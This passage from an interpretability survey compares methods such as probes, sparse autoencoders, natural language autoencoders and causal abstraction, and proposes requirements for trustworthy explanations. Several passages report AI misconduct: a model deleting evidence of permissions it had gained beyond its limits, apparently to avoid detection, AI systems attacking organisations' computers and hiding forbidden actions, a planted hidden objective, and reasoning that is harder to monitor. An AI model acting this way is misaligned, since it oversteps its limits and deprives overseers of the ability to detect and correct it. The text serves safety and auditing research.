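This makes their position weaker than the claim in their title. Chess players call it a fork when one piece attacks two others at once. A beginner can learn the concept from that sentence, and the word then saves time. An auditor could report one problem to a developer in a paragraph, but researchers who want to combine hundreds of machine concepts would need shorter names.

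The experiments with new words don't show whether some concepts can't be explained even in a long description, because length, variety and incorrect answers already had ordinary names. AlphaZero's concepts are a better test, but Schut and colleagues didn't compare teaching by puzzles with teaching by written lessons. Their short summary was inadequate, but a few pages by a grandmaster who had mastered the concept might have done better.

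Appealing to alien concepts too readily is also risky. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that when people can't distinguish the heat maps of trained and untrained networks, one possible reason is that the maps show something people can't comprehend. That may be true, but one could say the same of any failed explanation. The chess study is more convincing because the grandmasters could have failed to improve.

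### How much a model can report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a language model can put only a small part of its own internal state into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a small share of brain activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically.

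Gurnee and colleagues use a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of intermediate layers. They helped develop global workspace theory in neuroscience and Anthropic invited their commentary, but they discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

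According to Apolo, a company blog, the J-space accounts for a few percent of the variance in activations. Even if that figure is right, the other 95 percent or so could still be describable in words. The lens detects what the model is disposed to say, and people may be able to describe what the model can't report. For example, people can't report how their visual system recognises a face, but scientists can describe parts of the process. AlphaZero produces no words, yet McGrath and colleagues found many named chess concepts in its activations.

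Natural language autoencoders recovered far more of the variance in Claude's activations from English text, but that doesn't contradict Apolo's figure. The autoencoders' text can include anything that helps identify the activation, such as the document's genre, whether or not the model was about to mention it. Identifying an activation isn't the same as describing it, so the autoencoders' score doesn't measure how much of the model's state people can put into words either.

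## What the cases have in common, and what a complete method would have to supply

Each case involved some version of three steps: finding a unit, describing it in words, and checking the description. The methods differ in which steps they carry out and which they leave to people or other models.

| Case and method | What the method finds by itself | What people or other models supply | How researchers checked the result |
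|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT: probes | The direction that best fits each label | The concepts, and a label for every square | Accuracy on new games, and changes to the represented board |
| Hidden cues: feature attribution | A score for each pixel | An image and an output; the viewer supplies the words | Planted cues and random weights |
| Image classifiers: labels for neurons | The best-fitting label for each neuron | A word list or a captioning model, and a set of images | Known class names and human ratings |
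| Image classifiers: grouping | Groups of pictures or patches that the network treats alike | A name for each group | Whether people agree on the name or can predict the classifier's answers |
| GPT-2: descriptions by GPT-4 | Nothing, since the units are the existing neurons | GPT-4 writes the words | A second model predicts activations from the words |
| Sparse autoencoders | A dictionary of directions | The size of the dictionary, and a name for each feature | Prediction from the names, probing, editing and random baselines |
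| Claude Opus 4.6: NLA | A text for each activation | A choice of layer and token; another model's summaries to start the training | Reconstruction, comparison with the prompt, and steering |
| Hidden objective: auditing agents | A written report on the model's aim | The tools, and the information that the model is misaligned | Comparison with the planted aim |
| AlphaZero: concept discovery | Directions that separate preferred lines of play from weaker ones | Chess positions, but no words | Whether a student network and four grandmasters learned to choose AlphaZero's moves |

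When these methods describe a representation in words, the words come from outside the network under study: from a person, a list or a language model. The NLA comes closest to an exception because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still had to begin the training with summaries from another model.

The less the investigator supplies, the harder it is to check the result. Researchers can plant a cue or an aim in a model so that they know the correct answer, but then they are testing the method on something they put there themselves.

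### Nine requirements

A complete method would take a network, without labels or suggested concepts, and produce descriptions people could rely on. The failures in the eight cases suggest nine requirements. Each test below is one way to check whether a method meets a requirement, and how strict the test should be depends on what the descriptions are for.

| Requirement | Pass test | Case that shows the need |
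|---|---|---|
| A justified unit | Descriptions of these units predict the network's behaviour better than descriptions of single neurons or random directions | In GPT-2, copying the neurons with the best-matching descriptions often did no more than copying random ones |
| An account of what the descriptions leave out | With only the described part of its activations, the network works nearly as well as before, and the researchers report the loss | A typical SAE left about 15 percent of the variance unexplained |
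| Words that can go beyond a list | The method describes a planted concept that is missing from every list it was given | INVERT called a detector for Chinese text "African chameleon" |
| A check independent of the describer | On new inputs, a judge that played no part in writing or training prefers a true description to a copy with one false claim | An NLA's own reconstructor hardly distinguished "trademark" from "copyright" |
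| The unit's role in the output | Changing the unit changes the output as described, and an equally large random change does not | Probes detected verb tense in models that had no use for it |
| Stability across seeds and datasets | A second run with another seed and other data leads to the same predictions | Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features |
| A comparison with random networks | The same procedure scores clearly lower on a copy with random weights | SAE features of random networks received high interpretability scores |
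| Stated uncertainty | About 80 percent of the claims marked "80 percent certain" turn out to be true | An NLA's description does not mark which of its claims are confabulations |
| Proof that people can use the result | People who have the descriptions predict new cases better than people who had other help | The study with grandmasters had no control group |

None of the methods in the eight cases passes all nine tests.

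The first test does not specify the right unit. Cammarata contrasts two strategies for finding it. Researchers can study the network's existing neurons and circuits, or they can list the features they expect to exist and train a second model to extract them. He objects that people who follow the second strategy usually ignore the original network. The same test applies to both, since researchers can compare predictions based on neurons with predictions based on SAE features.

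For the second requirement, explained variance is a poor measure, because a small part of an activation may determine the output. A more informative test is to put the described part back into the network and measure how well the network still works. In a forum thread, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting the reconstruction from an SAE of the time at a single layer usually made a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Tracing how features in different layers interact requires inserting several SAEs at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

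The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves, and newer SAEs may do better. But Bushnaq also says readers could miss the problem because most papers report the rise in loss, the standard measure of prediction error, on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 then looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but it is much worse, because getting from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more training than getting from 5.0 to 4.5.

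### Short or complete, readable or exact

Some of these requirements pull against each other. Suppose a neuron activates on 100 of 10,000 texts, and we have three candidate descriptions:

- "Formal writing" covers all 100 texts, but also 900 others.
- "Legal clauses" covers 60 of the 100 and no others.
- A list of twelve kinds of document covers 98 of the 100 and one other.

The list is by far the most accurate, but few people could keep it in mind while reading a new text. The other two descriptions are short, but "formal writing" is complete without being exact, so it gives false alarms, while "legal clauses" is exact but misses some cases. Which of them is better depends on which kind of error the reader would rather have.

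In a reply to Bushnaq, the interpretability researcher Leo Gao proposed judging SAEs on two scales, reconstruction and explainability. He counts a feature as explainable if people can state necessary and sufficient conditions for it to activate. Progress would then mean improving on one scale without getting worse on the other. This is a useful way to compare methods, but the two goals still conflict. When researchers shortened NLA descriptions to two or three sentences, reconstruction became much worse.

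Readability can also conflict with exactness. Huang and colleagues, for example, suggest replacing English with a programming language, which would be more exact but harder to read. A describer can also avoid mistakes by being vague, as the verbalizer did when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training. A test that only counts false claims will therefore favour empty descriptions, so it also has to measure how much more someone can predict with a description than without it.

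### Testing an account by swapping values

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define exactly when a high-level account is true of a network. The investigator writes the account as a small algorithm with named variables and picks the part of the network that should hold each variable. They then copy that part's activations from one run into another, make the same change in the algorithm and compare the outputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual score, intervention interchange accuracy, which is 1 when every possible swap has the same effect on the network as on the algorithm.

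The adding network is small enough to try this by hand. Its middle layer computes i + j, i + j + k, and k, and its output is the second of these numbers. We run it on (3, 4, 5), for which the output is 12, and insert values from a run on (1, 1, 1):

| Account | Where the account places the result | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network adds i and j by the middle layer, and k later | The first number | 2 + 5 = 7 | 12 |
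| The network adds all three by the middle layer | The second number | 3 | 3 |
| The network adds i and j by the middle layer, and k later | The second number minus the third | 2 + 5 = 7 | 7 |

In the last row, the investigator leaves the third number at 5 and sets the second to 7, so that their difference is 2. The output is then 7, as predicted.

The swaps rule out the first account. They would also rule out any account in which the network adds j and k first, because i and j reach the middle layer only as a sum. But the other two accounts pass the swap test for every pair of inputs, though they differ on whether the network has already added k by the middle layer. We can settle the question here by reading the weights, because the output layer copies the second number. In a large language model, the weights are much too complicated to read this way.

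A more basic limitation of causal abstraction, when the concepts are unknown, is that someone has to propose the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose candidates, and that researchers have so far proposed a few by hand. A program can search for where in the network a given algorithm fits best. But according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal abstraction methods can find explanations even for random networks.

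### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data can determine its value. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable. They trained a network to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is true if exactly one of them is on. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could examine every possible sub-network.

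They first tried removing every combination of neurons and connections and found 85 sub-networks that still gave the right answer every time. Then they looked for ways to read the neurons in each sub-network as logic gates. If a neuron's values for the four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, for instance, a cut between 0 and 1 makes it an "or" gate, and a cut between 1 and 2 makes it an "and" gate. A reading counted only if the gates in each layer followed from those in the layer before. Each sub-network had 536 readings on average, for a total of about 45,500.

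They also worked in the opposite direction, writing down two algorithms for exclusive-or and searching the whole network for places where each one passed every swap test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match.

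These totals include the same algorithm in different places, which many readers would consider a smaller disagreement than two different algorithms. But the search left out readings in which several neurons form one gate, so the true totals are higher.

The implications for large models are less clear. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four. A language model performs thousands of tasks with the same weights, which may allow fewer competing explanations. But a larger network also has many more possible sub-networks. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working sub-networks. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem might not affect large language models, but say that someone would have to show why it disappears.

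Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. In these experiments simplicity never singled out one explanation, and it would be odd to reject a completely different one because it needs one more neuron. A stricter version of causal abstraction might do better if it required an explanation to cover everything in the network and to give causal grounds for ignoring whatever it leaves out.

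Perhaps an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether that is enough. Makelov and colleagues had warned that an intervention can activate a pathway the network normally doesn't use, and the resulting explanation then misrepresents how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that their method still predicted the network's behavior correctly and could control it.

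The pragmatic view seems right as long as the rival explanations agree about the cases that matter, but they may not. When Claude Mythos Preview removed the evidence of its extra permissions, the NLA's descriptions presented the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. Routine tidying would also explain it. The two explanations predict different behavior if the model knew that nobody would ever check, which is exactly the case an auditor cares about. The auditor therefore needs to rule out only the rivals that would lead to a different decision.

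### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual significance threshold of 5 percent, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

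*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar demonstration using a copy of BERT with random weights. Several components of its activations for 300 IMDb sentences correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. The usual statistical correction would remove this result, but it doesn't help when an effect is well above chance and still no larger than in a random network. The paper therefore recommends testing findings against altered copies of the network.

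Comparing a network with a copy that has random weights shows whether training made any difference. Researchers can also randomize one block of layers, rotate a representation at random (as Bau and colleagues did to test whether individual neurons matter), or use a copy from partway through training. Neuroscientists can't compare a brain with one that has the same structure but random connections, whereas anyone with a network's code can easily make a randomized copy. Even so, the paper calls this kind of test a low bar.

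Its larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The explanation is a simpler model that stands in for the network, and researchers should declare which questions it is meant to answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. For example, an auditor might ask how a model's replies would change without a reward formula in the prompt, limit the explanation to 100 words, and measure error as the share of replies a reader predicts wrongly. Two very different methods could then compete on the same task.

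The paper also separates four things that can go wrong:

- The result varies with the seed or the data.
- No explanation of the permitted form fits the network well.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The measurement doesn't match the claim, as when someone cites a probe's accuracy as proof that a model uses a concept.

Repeating an experiment with ten seeds and reporting the spread only partly meets the requirement to state uncertainty, because the spread measures only variation between seeds. If several explanations are equally good and the method always returns the same one, the spread will be small, but the claim may still be wrong.

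The remedies for competing explanations also differ. With probes, heat maps and SAEs, the data fit many explanations, and it helps to restrict the form of the explanation. With interventions, explanations often compete because the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own. If researchers disable one pathway, another may take over, so they need more targeted interventions.

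Researchers can use the framework to test a description but not to find one. Someone also has to choose the questions. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a model favours whatever reward models score highly won't think to ask about it. A broad sample of ordinary prompts might reveal the model's odd behaviour, but probably not the aim behind it.

### A definition that depends on the user

Barbiero and colleagues instead ask what would make a function interpretable. Their definition depends on whether a particular user agrees with the function, so every function is interpretable in principle, provided a suitable user exists. A description of AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre might be interpretable to a world champion but to almost nobody else.

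The definition also requires a translation between the network's terms and the user's. Barbiero and colleagues call a translation sound if both terms apply to the same objects. For example, "red" can be translated into Latin as "rubrum", which applies to the same things, but not as "unum", which means "one". By this standard, "African chameleon" was an unsound translation for a neuron that responded to Chinese text.

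To reduce the number of cases to check, Barbiero and colleagues look for a small set of concepts that is enough to determine the output. In their notation, Y is the output, C is the set of concepts, X<sub>j</sub> is any feature of the input outside that set, and I measures shared information:

I(Y; X<sub>j</sub> | C) = 0

Once someone knows the concepts, they can learn nothing more about the output from the remaining features. If ten yes-or-no concepts satisfy this condition, there are only 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations to check. A full check can provably take fewer steps than going through every input if and only if such a set of concepts exists and the translation is sound.

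The theorem makes two of the nine requirements precise, since the equation defines when a list of concepts leaves nothing out and soundness defines when a label is right. But it assumes that someone already has the concepts, and it covers only their combinations. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested a limit of about 32 concepts per explanation, which still allows 4.3 billion combinations, so for a large model a user would again have to rely on samples.

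### Building the concepts in

A more radical answer is to train networks that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining finished ones. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training does nothing to connect a model's computation to variables that people have names for, so explanations added afterwards by methods like probing and SAEs may not be true of the model.

In the language model Steerling-8B, the score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed part. Suppose "contract law" contributes 1.2 to a word's score, "formal tone" 0.5 and the unnamed part 0.8. The score is 2.5, and removing "contract law" lowers it to exactly 1.3. This design directly addresses two of the hardest requirements, because each concept's role in the output and the size of the unnamed part both follow from the architecture.

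Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of compute. They report that this constraint caused only a small loss in performance, which did not grow with scale. The module makes up 4 percent of the weights in Steerling-8B, and they expect it to make up less than 1 percent in the largest models. By their measures, larger models were also easier to interpret, predicting the concepts in a text more accurately and routing more of each prediction through named concepts. The company made these measurements itself, and the largest model has 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems probably have.

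The concept names still come from outside the model. Software built the library by attaching hundreds of millions of free-form tags to millions of documents and merging the tags into concepts, so the library covers only what the software could name in existing text. The exact sum also covers only the last step, after an ordinary transformer has worked out how strongly each concept applies. Someone therefore still has to check that the concept labelled "contract law" responds to contract law and to nothing else, which is the same problem as checking the description of a neuron.

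A hospital or bank that can choose its model may still do best with this option, because it can see how much of a decision the named concepts account for.

### The case against one framework

Some researchers have decided to stop looking for a complete method and work on particular problems instead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer networks. They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and that interpretability researchers are especially well placed to solve. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* the next day, Nanda described measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems on today's models. One such task would be finding a secret word that a model has learned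 to conceal.

Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. It used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize, at several levels of abstraction.

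One reason Lindsey gives is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more reasoning happens only in the activations, developers now need tools that can read activations, even incomplete ones.

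Another reason is that there are now real incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked the computers of real organisations and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation led it to act. They have to explain their findings to the public, and they can't wait for a description of every component in the network.

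The practical approach also makes the nine requirements more manageable, because no single use needs all of them. A developer who wants an alarm that goes off when a model is about to delete evidence needs low rates of misses and false alarms on realistic cases, but doesn't need a unique explanation or even a readable one. An investigator who wants to tell the public why a model deleted evidence needs much more, including an intervention that distinguishes the stated cause from other possible causes.

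People have to choose the problems, and they mostly choose ones they already know about. A proxy task measures how well a method finds the kind of thing the task's designers thought to plant. A team that judges its work by such tasks could get steadily better at them without getting better at noticing kinds of failure that nobody has imagined. Lindsey's team partly guards against this by continuing its basic research, and investigations of real incidents can turn up surprises.

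The ambitious programme still has defenders. Cammarata thinks understanding whole networks may be far more feasible than most people believe. thezvi, who reviewed the reactions to Cammarata's essay, considers the essay an important advance but sees no sign that interpretability is about to be solved. If independent audits confirm that most neurons in the largest models have one main function, a full description would take considerably less work, and the two teams would have weaker reasons for setting it aside.
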